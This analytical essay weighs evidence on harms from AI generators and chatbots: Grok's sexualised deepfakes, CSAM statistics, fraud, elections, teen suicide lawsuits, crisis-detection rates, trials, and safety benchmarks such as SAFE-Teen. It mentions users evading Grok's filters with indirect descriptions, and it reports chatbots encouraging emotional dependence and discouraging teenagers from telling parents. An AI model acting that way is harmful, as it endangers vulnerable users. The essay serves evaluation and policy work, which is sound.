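In June 2026 the magazine WIRED found dozens of sexualised fakes of famous women on Grok's own website. According to InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026), the women included the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, and some of the pictures and videos looked like real photography while others were stylised. Users got round the filters by describing a scene indirectly instead of asking for nudity. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) adds that guides to doing this were circulating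 openly. xAI removed the links that WIRED had found, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026).

WIRED found dozens of pictures, far fewer than the millions in January, but it was looking for examples and did not estimate the total. Canada's privacy commissioner had also seen no evidence that the new restrictions worked, InternetUA reports. *X continues to host CSAM content* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found in September that Grok was still generating banned content.

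xAI blames its users. In the July lawsuit against one of them, it called Grok a "neutral tool" and said that its reports had helped police make at least 244 arrests, according to Novak (2026), in *Elon Musk Trained Grok Users to Expect Sexual Deepfakes*. The American clearing house that receives such reports has been less impressed. It said that more than 90% of xAI's were useless because they lacked key information, as Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, reports. In November Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, alleging that it had deliberately given Grok weak safeguards to attract users. The company replied that it had "acted promptly" to tighten them.

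### How researchers arrived at 3 million images

The best-known figures for the episode are 3 million sexualised images, including 23,000 of children. They come from Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), and the method is simple enough to follow by hand:

1. Grok posted about 4.6 million images on X from 29 December to 8 January.
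2. The researchers took a random sample of 20,000, so each image in the sample stands for about 231 images on the site.
3. An AI tool classed 12,995 of the sample as sexualised. A further AI-assisted search, with a manual check, found that 101 of these appeared to show children.
4. Multiplying by 231 gives about 3 million sexualised images and about 23,300 of children.

A different random sample would have given slightly different numbers. The count of something rare typically varies by about its square root, which for 101 is about 10. Doubling that gives the usual 95% margin of error, so the count could plausibly have been anywhere from 81 to 121, and the estimate for children runs from about 19,000 to 28,000. The larger estimate is much more precise relative to its size, with a sampling error of about 30,000 either way.

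Mistakes by the AI tool could matter more than sampling error. The tool scored 95% on F1, a measure that combines false alarms and missed cases. The two kinds of mistake would roughly cancel out if they were about equally common, but if they all went in one direction, the estimate of 3 million could be wrong by about 300,000, ten times the sampling error. The count of pictures of children is more likely to be too low than too high, because the manual check would have removed most false alarms but couldn't recover images that the tool had missed.

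Two other groups counted different things over slightly different days. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a study for the research group AI Forensics, counted people in minimal clothing, and Conger and colleagues counted only women.

| Study | Images examined | Period | What it counted | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | about 20,000 | 25 December to 1 January | people in minimal attire | 53% |
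| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 | 29 December to 8 January | photorealistic sexualised images of anyone | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | 1 to 7 January | sexualised images of women | at least 41% |

The three agree well enough to show that sexualised pictures made up a very large part of what Grok was producing.

### What the 23,000 figure does not include

The Center's broad definition of "sexualised" covered sexual poses, sexual fluids, and anyone in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, so a realistic picture of a child in a bikini counted. The researchers didn't see the requests or the original photographs, so they couldn't tell which images showed real people, which people had consented, or which originals were already sexualised. They left cartoons out of the 23,000. Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026) gives a separate estimate of about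 9,900 cartoon-style images of children.

Some later accounts misstate what the number measures. Vergnolle refers to at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material, and The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* reports one such image every 41 seconds. The Center didn't classify the 101 pictures in its sample as illegal, though some may well have been, and its researchers took steps to avoid viewing abuse material. "At least" is also wrong, because 23,000 is the middle of a range.

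According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, 29% of the 101 pictures were still on X on 15 January, and even deleted ones could remain available to anyone with the direct link.

### Child sexual abuse material

Other sources give better evidence that people use generators to make illegal material. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and gets it removed, saw dark-web forum users sharing topless pictures of girls and saying Grok had made them. The charity's *Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'* (2026) relies on those users' word that the tool was Grok. In September a survivor of abuse alleged in a lawsuit that Grok had used photographs of her to generate new illegal images. *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk's AI chatbot used photos* (Robins-Early, 2026) reports that Musk denied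 knowing of "any naked underage images" from Grok.

The foundation's annual figures cover all generators. Its analysts found 13 AI-made videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. About two-thirds of the 2025 videos fell into the most severe category in British law. The foundation can count only the videos it finds, so some of the increase may come from searching harder in 2025, but a more than 260-fold increase is too large for that to be the main explanation. The increase also coincided with improvements in video models.

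AI videos are still a small part of the problem. The foundation confirmed about 312,000 reports of child abuse material of every kind in 2025. But people can make AI material from photographs of children who have never met an abuser, including ordinary school pictures, and can produce new images of past victims indefinitely. Editing software already made this possible, but convincing images took skill and patience, and convincing video was hardly possible at all.

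### What the audit of European politicians found

The audit of the European Parliament by Shultz and colleagues is useful because it started from a complete list of people rather than from known victims. The researchers searched Google from 26 to 30 September 2026 and sorted each result by type without downloading any pictures.

The finding that about one in six women members are affected covers very different situations. Eight members, all women, had manipulated sexual images online at the time, about 3% of the women in the Parliament. For 37 members, at least one search result led to a page whose content was gone or had perhaps never existed, since some sites use politicians' names only to attract visitors. For 26, results remained from sites that the authorities had already shut down. A member could be in more than one group.

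The one-in-six figure therefore measures exposure, not the share who have a fake nude in circulation. The audit also can't show how much of this exposure is due to generators, because the sites included collections of leaked and candid photographs, and there is no equivalent count from before generators existed. On the other hand, it couldn't detect pictures in private chat groups, where schoolchildren and colleagues are more likely to share them. The researchers cite a survey by the German organisation HateAid in which 22% of women in politics who had experienced digital violence had considered leaving political work altogether.

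### Fraud

Video generators make it possible to impersonate everyone else on a video call, which ordinary office software never did. In the most famous case, in Hong Kong in early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred about $25 million after a call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and several colleagues.

The case doesn't show how often this happens, and the FBI's figures are probably the best available measure. Its complaints centre recorded about 22,000 complaints involving AI in 2025, with losses of about $893 million, or around 4% of the nearly $21 billion in losses that Americans reported to the centre that year. The AI figure includes chatbots and cloned voices, so the share due to image and video generators is smaller. It is also incomplete, because many victims never learn that the person on the screen was fake.

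Even the $893 million isn't all extra harm, because someone who loses money to a bogus investment advertised with an AI-generated likeness of a celebrity might have lost it to the same scheme with a stolen photograph. Much larger totals circulate, but many of them are forecasts or come from companies that sell detection software.

### Elections

Predictions of harm have been least accurate for elections. Many commentators expected large numbers of convincing fakes in 2024, when countries with about half the world's population held national elections. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, found 16 viral cases of AI fakes or disinformation in that year's British general election, and 11 in the European and French elections combined. It found no evidence that any of them had changed a result.

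Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue for regulating AI after release, examined 78 political deepfakes from elections around the world in 2024. In half of them, nobody was trying to deceive. Some candidates, for example, had used AI to translate their own speeches. Narayanan and Kapoor judged that people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI, by editing a clip or giving an old one a false caption.

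Barari, Lucas and Munger found similar evidence in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media* (2025), an experiment that presented invented political scandals to Americans as video, audio or text. The fake video convinced nearly half of its viewers, but the fake audio and text were about as convincing, so the video generator added almost nothing to the deception.

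These studies cover the 2024 elections, which came before video models that could produce matching speech, and no study of this kind could detect a few thousand votes moved in one district. They also measure only effects on voters. If a candidate stands down because of a fake nude, the election changes without anybody being deceived, and a count of viral disinformation could easily miss it.

### Evidence on 3D generators

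Evidence that 3D generators cause harm is very limited. Nobody seems to have published counts of abuse, fraud or injury caused by them comparable to the figures for images and video, and most concerns are speculative.

3D generators add almost no risk of printed weapons, the usual worry about them, as long as the existing designs are better. People have shared working designs for printable guns since 2013, and there is no particular reason to expect a generator trained to make objects that look right to produce a part that survives an explosion. Sexual 3D models of real people are a more realistic concern, because somebody who can make a fake picture will probably want to make one that moves and responds. The law could treat those models the same way as fake pictures. On present evidence, there is no good reason to give 3D tools their own testing regime.

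### What older tools could already do

Fake nudes are much older than AI. In 2019 an app called DeepNude was automatically undressing women in photographs. Its maker withdrew it within days, but copies survived. Many similar tools followed, and some advertised on X. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, quotes a post inviting readers to see a neighbour without clothes, and argues that the site's problem goes well beyond Grok. A man who wanted a single fake nude of a particular woman could have got it before December 2025.

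Grok increased the number of people who did it. Users needed no skill, and the feature was free until 8 January. The number of pictures fell sharply once X began charging, which suggests that many users weren't determined enough to pay even a small amount, let alone look for a specialist site.

Grok also produced sexualised images much faster than people could by hand. The Center estimated that it made 190 a minute, or 11,400 an hour. If a skilled Photoshop user needed an hour for each picture, matching that rate would take 11,400 people working continuously.

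Reach may have mattered most. Grok posted the pictures publicly, often beneath the woman's own photograph, where her friends and colleagues could see them, whereas an undressing site gives the picture to the person who asked for it. Conger and colleagues compare Grok with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual fakes, which held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. The totals aren't directly comparable, because videos took more work than Grok's still pictures and many of Grok's pictures were milder, but the forum had taken years to build its collection.

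A closer comparison comes from the researcher Genevieve Oh, who counted Grok's output on X over 24 hours in early January. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that Grok produced about 6,700 undressed or sexually suggestive images an hour, while the other five leading websites averaged 79. Even if nine-tenths of Grok's images were too mild to count, the rest would still be more than eight times that average.

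These counts don't measure how many Grok users would otherwise have gone to another tool. Finding out would require measuring whether traffic to the undressing sites fell in January and rose again after X's restrictions. But those sites were producing so few pictures by comparison that displaced users could account for only a small part of Grok's total, so most of Grok's pictures would probably not have been made without it.

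The marginal risk of a generator depends heavily on where a company puts it. An undressing model on an obscure website adds little to what people can already do if fifty others are available. The same model behind a button under every photograph on a social network can add millions of pictures in a week. xAI's description of Grok as a neutral tool also fits a model on a separate website better than it fits Grok on X. A Photoshop user makes the fake and decides whether to publish it, whereas on X the company's software did the editing and its account posted the result.

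## Whether chatbots do harm that ordinary software does not

Unlike image generators, which mostly harm people who aren't using them, chatbots mostly harm their own users. In that respect they are closer to ordinary software, whose customers chose the product and can stop using it. People who want special rules for chatbots argue that stopping is harder than it sounds, because chatbots converse, remember what users said and act as if they care. The dispute is about whether those features create a hazard that ordinary software lacks, and how many people it harms.

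### How a conversation could become dangerous

People encountered dangerous information and grew attached to software long before chatbots were popular. A search engine can lead a distressed person to a harmful page, and users of some web forums were already encouraging suicide. In 1966 the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that mostly turned users' statements into questions, and he was disturbed by how readily people confided in it.

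Critics of modern chatbots describe a feedback loop. A lonely user tells the chatbot a secret. The chatbot answers warmly, because its developers trained it partly on the kinds of answers people prefer. Each reply depends on the conversation so far, so a dark conversation can make later replies darker too. The memory feature can bring the subject back the next day, and a question at the end of each reply invites another message. After some weeks the user may be spending hours a day talking to a chatbot that is always available and never contacts a parent.

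Tech Justice Law's *Lacey v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* describes ChatGPT in similar terms. The group represents the father of Amaurie Lacey, who died by suicide at 17, and alleges that OpenAI designed the GPT-4o model to track past conversations, mirror users' emotions, prolong engagement and respond with affection. The Kentucky Attorney General makes a related complaint about Character.AI, quoting its marketing claim that "Characters are good at pretending to be real". These features also have ordinary uses. A language tutor, for example, needs to remember past lessons and ask questions.

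OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards work well in short conversations but can become less reliable in long ones, according to THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025). In *Helping people when they need it most*, the company also admitted that it had sometimes failed to block content it should have blocked, usually because its classifier, a program that sorts messages by risk, had underestimated how serious the content was. These admissions are about the product in general and not about any particular death. But safeguards that weaken during a long conversation are an unusual fault, since ordinary software, such as an accounting program, has bugs but doesn't usually become less accurate the longer someone uses it in one sitting.

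### Sewell Setzer, Juliana Peralta and Adam Raine

Families have filed lawsuits blaming chatbots for many deaths. No court has decided whether a chatbot caused any of the deaths in the three best-known cases.

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI that October. She alleged that he had become emotionally and sexually involved with its characters, withdrawn from his family and exchanged messages with one of them shortly before he died. In this case, Judge Conway treated the app partly as a product. Character.AI's founders and Google, which had ties to the company, joined it in the January 2026 settlement. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*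 (2026). The Associated Press (2026) reported that the court documents did not disclose the terms. The settlement does not establish whether the chatbot or the company was to blame.

Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado, died by suicide in November 2023. Her parents' suit against Character.AI was one of three that families filed on the same day in September 2025, according to Law360's *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. Her parents allege that she repeatedly told a character about her suicidal thoughts, and that it kept her talking without directing her to anyone who could help. ABC 17 News reported that in January 2026 the defendants settled four more cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The Peralta case appears to be one of them.

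The Peralta family's allegation is largely about what the chatbot failed to do. People don't expect a spreadsheet to notice that its user is suicidal, so the claim makes sense only if a company that invites children to confide in its product owes them more than a company that sells spreadsheets does. The settlement did not resolve that question.

Adam Raine, the 16-year-old for whom California named Adam's Law, died in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, negligence and strict liability for a defective product. They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that OpenAI had the technology to cut off such conversations, because it already blocked users who asked for copyrighted material (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025).

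OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the teenager's death. In a court filing described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he told it his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it.

Much of what both sides say could be true. A chatbot can recommend a helpline 100 times and undermine that advice in its other replies. A history of suicidal thoughts makes it harder to show that the chatbot caused the death, but a bad reply could also hurt people with that history most.

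The case is still far from a verdict. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) grouped it with other suits about ChatGPT. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that the judge in charge was still appointing lead lawyers for the plaintiffs in August 2026. OpenAI has asked the public to reserve judgement until the facts come out in court.

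### The newer suits and the collapse of Character.AI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight American states sued OpenAI, four months after Florida did. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states mainly accuse the company of deception, saying it called its products safe when they were harmful, particularly to children. Individuals filed four more suits the same day, including one, announced by Tech Justice Law (2026), over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib.

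The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of the harm. Bernard and Hendrix point out that the eight states share outside lawyers and that their complaints contain long identical passages, so the complaints are closer to one set of allegations than to eight. Tech Justice Law has also brought a dozen earlier cases. But most families with a similar story probably never sue.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy two days before the states sued OpenAI. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". The company had barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025. It kept operating while it looked for a buyer, and Disney agreed to pay $20 million to license its intellectual property.

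Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes a notice in which a coalition of attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that any sale would have to deal with "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues". They said the service had more than 20 million monthly users and that the company knew its chatbots posed serious risks. In early December the company announced that a buyer had won the platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to the court's approval, and that the accounts and data of under-18s would not transfer.

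The bankruptcy shows that legal risk can help cause a chatbot company to fail. It isn't evidence of how many users the chatbots hurt, because lawsuits are expensive whether or not the claims are true, and the chief executive also named other problems.

### How many users show signs of a crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) has the best figures on how common these conversations are. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so even very small percentages meant a lot of people. The last column multiplies each percentage by 800 million, so 0.15% becomes 1.2 million people.

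| What the conversation suggests | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People a week, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

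The rows overlap because one person can show more than one kind of sign. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published newer rates, but its *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) says that weekly users had passed 900 million by February. If the first rate had stayed the same, it would have applied to about 1.35 million of them.

OpenAI warns that its detection produces false alarms, and this problem is worse for rare conditions. If 1,000 of a million users are planning suicide, a detector that catches 90% of them finds 900. If it also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other users, it adds 999 false alarms. The measured rate would then be 0.19% when the true rate was 0.10%, and more than half of the people flagged would not have been planning suicide. The measured rate can also be too low, since a detector tuned to avoid false alarms will miss people, and some users never tell the chatbot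 how they feel.

### Why the 1.2 million figure can't show what chatbots do

Even if OpenAI's 0.15% figure were exact, it would not show whether ChatGPT harmed these users, because it would be the same under at least three explanations. The 1.2 million people might have become suicidal partly because of ChatGPT. They might have been suicidal already and typed it into the program they had open. Or they might have been in an even worse state without somewhere to say it.

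A rough comparison suggests that the second explanation could account for much of the number, and that a number of this size could plausibly arise even if the chatbot had no effect on anybody. In a US government survey for 2023, about 1.4% of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. If each episode lasted four weeks, about 0.11% of adults would be in one in any given week, not far from OpenAI's figure. The four weeks are a guess, and ChatGPT's users are younger than the average adult and live all over the world.

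The same reasoning applies to deaths. The World Health Organization's estimate of 727,000 suicides in 2021 is about nine for every 100,000 people. At that rate, about 72,000 of 800 million people would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect, and some of them would have talked to one beforehand. So a list of deaths, however long, can't show whether chatbots raise the suicide rate. If ChatGPT raised its users' risk by 1%, it would cause about 720 extra deaths a year. That is far more than all the lawsuits describe, yet the increase would be hard to see in national statistics. A 1% reduction in risk would prevent about as many deaths, but court cases would contain no evidence of it.

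A chatbot's replies to people in crisis are easier to measure, and the developer can change them quickly. OpenAI tested its October 2025 model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. By its automated scoring, 91% of the replies met the company's standards, up from 77% for the previous version. The score rose from 50% to 97% on emotional reliance, and from 27% to 92% on psychosis, mania and similar problems. OpenAI chose the tests, wrote the standards and did the scoring. It also found that the clinicians it consulted agreed with one another about which replies were acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time.

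The scores are still useful because they show that the same troubled user could get a much worse reply in August than in October. That difference comes from the product, not the user. The scores don't estimate how ordinary conversations go, because OpenAI picked examples that were likely to go wrong. Long conversations remained a problem for longer. In May 2026, when it published *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), OpenAI was still releasing updates to catch danger that builds up gradually.

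### What the trials found on loneliness and dependence

Measuring how chatbots affect people requires an experiment that randomly assigns participants to different conditions. The best known is a trial that OpenAI ran with the MIT Media Lab, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a way of talking (text, a neutral voice or a warmer, more expressive voice) with a type of subject (personal, impersonal or anything they liked).

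By the end of the study, participants were on average very slightly less lonely and spent slightly less time with other people. Both changes were about 0.02 points, on a 1-to-4 scale for loneliness and a 0-to-5 scale for time with others. The study had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the time of year could explain the changes.

The most quoted result is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But the researchers assigned people to voices and topics, not to amounts of use. Perhaps long conversations made people lonely, or perhaps people whose month was going badly talked to ChatGPT more. The team's two preregistered questions were about the type of chatbot and the type of conversation, according to the companion paper, *Investigating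 Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). The finding is therefore weak evidence that heavy use causes these outcomes, though it is a good reason to run another trial.

The one clear effect of the warm voice was that people talked longer, averaging 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 minutes for people using text, an increase of about 40%. Participants were assigned to a version at random, so the design must have caused most of that difference. A company that wanted people to stay longer could use this result.

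The warm voice did not make people more dependent, which counts against the theory that simulated affection is the main danger. For the same amount of daily use, the warm-voice group scored 0.11 points lower on dependence than the text group, on a scale from 1 to 5. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended ones. These comparisons are hard to interpret because the voice affected how long people talked, so adjusting for daily use removes part of the voice's effect.

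The trial provides little evidence about children like Sewell Setzer. Its participants were 40 years old on average, most had never used a companion chatbot, and even the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day.

In December 2025, a British team led by Hannah Rose Kirk tested simulated affection more directly. In trials with about 3,500 participants, the team varied how strongly a chatbot acted as if it wanted a relationship with the user. Stronger versions of this behavior produced more signs of attachment, but a month of emotional conversations brought no clear benefit to people's mental or social health. The trials are better evidence than the warm-voice result that simulated affection can create attachment, though attachment without a measurable decline in health is not yet an injury.

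### Trials that found a benefit

Some trials found that chatbots help. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants who talked to a companion chatbot every day for a week felt less lonely after each session than before it. They were also less lonely than a control group on four of the seven days. The control group improved as well, perhaps because the daily check-ins felt caring. The analysis included only people who completed all seven days, so it left out anyone who disliked the chatbot enough to quit. A one-week study also can't detect whether people who feel better after each session are harmed over a year.

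The strongest evidence of benefit is for Therabot, a therapy chatbot built by researchers at Dartmouth College. Their trial, published in March 2025, covered 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety or at high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks, and the rest went on a waiting list. On average, depression symptoms fell by 51% among users with depression, and anxiety symptoms fell by 31% among those with anxiety. Both reductions were much larger than those in the waiting-list group.

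Those effects are large, but people on a waiting list know that they are getting no treatment, which tends to make any treatment look better. The researchers had also trained Therabot on conversations written for therapy, and staff monitored its messages and stepped in when necessary. A companion app that a 13-year-old uses alone at night has neither that training nor that supervision.

The Therabot trial disproves the broadest claim against chatbots, that confiding in a machine is harmful in itself. Users confided in Therabot a great deal, and most got better. The trial also gives regulators a reason to be careful with bans, because a rule that stopped every chatbot from discussing suicide could cut off people who have nowhere else to talk about it.

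### How chatbots answer simulated children

No ethics board would let researchers leave suicidal teenagers alone with an untested chatbot, so several groups have posed as teenagers themselves. In 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. It then sent 60 such prompts repeatedly to the underlying model and judged 53% of the 1,200 replies harmful. The second test used OpenAI's service for developers, so it may have bypassed protections that exist only in the ChatGPT app.

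Two American campaign groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, spent 50 hours on Character.AI using accounts registered to children. They recorded 669 harmful interactions, roughly one every four and a half minutes. The groups defined harm broadly and set out to find it, so an ordinary child would probably encounter less. But the testers were adults doing research, and a lonely child might unintentionally steer a conversation toward worse harm.

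In a comparison published in *JAMA Network Open* in October 2025, researchers presented 25 chatbots with the same kinds of simulated teenage health emergencies, including suicidal thoughts. General assistants responded appropriately in 83% of conversations, and companion chatbots in only 22%. Both run on language models, so the technology doesn't make this gap unavoidable. Companies that sell companion chatbots have either chosen to make them respond differently or not checked how they respond.

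These audits show that an outsider with a few weeks and a modest budget can find such replies. They can't measure how often real children receive them, or what happens to those children afterwards.

### Toys with chatbots inside

There is much less evidence on toys. The main source is the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group that tested several talking toys before Christmas 2025. A teddy bear called Kumma, which ran on an OpenAI model, told testers where to find dangerous household objects and discussed sexual subjects in detail. The toys' safeguards tended to weaken as conversations went on, a weakness OpenAI had already admitted in ChatGPT. The bear's maker suspended sales, and OpenAI temporarily cut off the company's access to the model. There is good reason to be stricter with talking toys than with a website for adults, because the toys reach children who can't yet read a warning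 and may not understand that the toy isn't alive. But these tests don't show how months with such a toy affect a young child, and there is no good evidence on that yet.

### Which harms are new, and which are unproven

The October complaints against OpenAI involve several kinds of harm, only some of which depend on conversation. They include poor tax advice, which accounting software can also give, and the collection of children's data without proper consent, which games and social networks were doing long before ChatGPT. Existing consumer and privacy law deals with both. The harm from dangerous medical advice depends partly on conversation. Websites have always offered such advice, but they can't reassure a worried reader that it applies to the exact symptoms she has just described.

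The states also accuse ChatGPT of encouraging delusions and failing to discourage suicide, and the families say it drew children away from the people around them. These harms require software that can hold a conversation. A customer database cannot agree with a user that the neighbours are reading his thoughts, or persuade a boy not to talk to his mother. On this evidence, the hazard is real and ordinary software doesn't have it. OpenAI has admitted that its protections weakened in long conversations, and in the audits chatbots gave dangerous replies to users who appeared to be children.

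Nobody has shown that chatbots cause more suicide, psychosis or loneliness overall than there would be without them. They could harm a small group and help a much larger one. A longer trial with a group that used no chatbot would help, but it couldn't ethically include the people at greatest risk. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025, which might offer another way to find out. If a court or regulator gave researchers access to the records, they could compare emergency visits for self-harm before and after the change among teenagers who had used the service heavily and similar teenagers who had not.

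The answer would matter a great deal for a proposal to ban companion chatbots for children, but much less for a rule about particular replies. If a chatbot discourages a suicidal child from telling a parent, its maker should fix that dangerous fault even if the chatbot comforts a million other people.

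## Whether tests before release find the harms that matter

With modest resources, campaigners posing as teenagers got dangerous replies from chatbots already on the market. The companies could have run the same tests before release. The amount of harm a law requiring such tests would prevent depends on which faults the tests can find. So far, they have been good at finding faults that show up often in a single answer, but much worse at finding faults that take weeks to develop or that nobody thought to look for.

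Most tests of generative systems follow the same steps:

1. List the harms the system could cause.
2. Write requests that might produce those harms, or collect real ones.
3. Put the requests to the system and save the outputs.
4. Have people, or another AI model, grade each output against written criteria.
5. Divide the number of failures by the number of requests to get a failure rate.
6. Compare that rate with a limit chosen beforehand.

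### Testing an image generator

*FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied the first five steps to 11 image generators. It tests for pictures that are dangerous because of what people can do with them, such as forged credentials, imitation web pages and diagrams of hazardous procedures, while most earlier image benchmarks tested for pornography, gore and hate. One of its examples is a cheerful cartoon poster that gives unsafe advice about medication.

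The team listed five ways a picture can help someone do harm and ten subjects, including fraud and self-harm. AI agents drafted requests for combinations of the two. Five people reviewed each draft that reached them, and at least four had to approve it. The team gave the remaining 669 requests to every generator. Three AI models from different companies then scored each picture from 1 to 5 on how fully it achieved the harmful purpose and how usable it was. People also scored 300 of the pictures, and their scores closely matched the AI scores.

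On average, the generators refused only 2.45% of the 669 requests. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 refused the most, at 36 (5.38%), but the pictures it did produce achieved the harmful purpose most fully, scoring 4.93 out of 5. A more capable generator can therefore be more dangerous than a weaker one even if it refuses more often.

Companies can also use a separate filter to check the generator's output. Zhu and colleagues tested five existing filters on 500 harmful pictures, and the best caught 44% of them. The team's own filter, which checks separately for each kind of harmful use, caught up to 90.8%.

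Zhu and colleagues did not choose a limit, and it is hard to say what it should be. A generator strict enough to refuse all 669 requests would probably also refuse a film-maker who needs a fake certificate as a prop.

*T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), another image benchmark, contains 6,432 requests in 14 subcategories and concludes that current generators still pose significant risks. For *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), researchers automatically rewrote ordinary news captions as unsafe requests and tried them on five open models, including versions that users had modified to get round the restrictions. The models made harmful pictures about as well as they made harmless ones.

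Video is harder to test because a clip can begin harmlessly and end in violence, so the grader has to judge the whole clip. *SafeGen-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark for systems that animate a still picture according to a written instruction. It focuses on what happens over the course of the clip, and pairs 392 pictures with instructions in ten categories. That is only about 40 tests per category, enough to find common faults but not rare ones.

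### Testing a chatbot

A chatbot's replies depend on the conversation so far, so a fixed list of questions can't test the chatbot fully. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an AI model to play the user. Twelve clinicians helped to design the test, which starts from 106 scenarios about teenagers aged 13 to 17. The simulated teenager opens the conversation and replies to the chatbot for up to 20 exchanges.

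At certain points the researchers copied the conversation and continued each copy with a different reply. If the chatbot suggested telling a parent, for example, the teenager agreed in one copy and refused in the other. The copies were identical up to that point, so the teenager's answer must explain most of the difference in what followed. This branching turned the 106 scenarios into 983 versions, and running them on 18 chatbots produced 32,555 conversations. Another AI model graded these on 22 criteria, such as whether the chatbot responded to hints of suicide or encouraged the teenager to depend on it.

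The team ran each scenario with and without a standing instruction that told the chatbot that the user was a teenager and that safety came first. The overall failure rate was 43.3% without the instruction and 24.9% with it, but some failures hardly changed:

| What the chatbot got wrong | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
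| Crossing romantic or sexual boundaries | 26% | 5% |
| Helping with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Not responding properly to indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |
| Not responding properly to self-harm | about 75% | about 75% |

The instruction worked best on behaviour that a company can simply tell a chatbot to avoid. It did much less to help chatbots detect what a teenager was hinting at.

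These rates depend heavily on how the researchers counted, because a chatbot failed a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any version of that scenario. Across individual conversations without the instruction, the failure rate was only 19.9% when the teenager accepted help and 23.7% when the teenager declined it. Both ways of counting are reasonable, and a parent would want to know about the worst version. But a newspaper could report that the same chatbot fails a fifth of the time or nearly half the time, depending on which count it used.

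The grading is also uncertain. In a check on 30 conversations, the AI grader matched the clinicians' majority view 91% of the time, but most of those judgements were about whether a criterion applied. On the 58 judgements about the quality of a reply, agreement was 0.66, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Small differences between chatbots could therefore come from grading errors, but the gap between the best chatbot without the instruction, at 14.0%, and the worst, at 62.4%, is much too large for such errors to explain.

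Several other groups have built similar tests. Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues (2025), in *MindEval*, simulated therapy patients and found that automatic grades correlated strongly with experts' judgements. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) describes a test of nine chatbots with 30 simulated users, each with one of five psychiatric vulnerabilities and one of six reasons for starting the conversation. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), the grader separately records how serious the danger is, whether the chatbot recognised it, and what the chatbot did.

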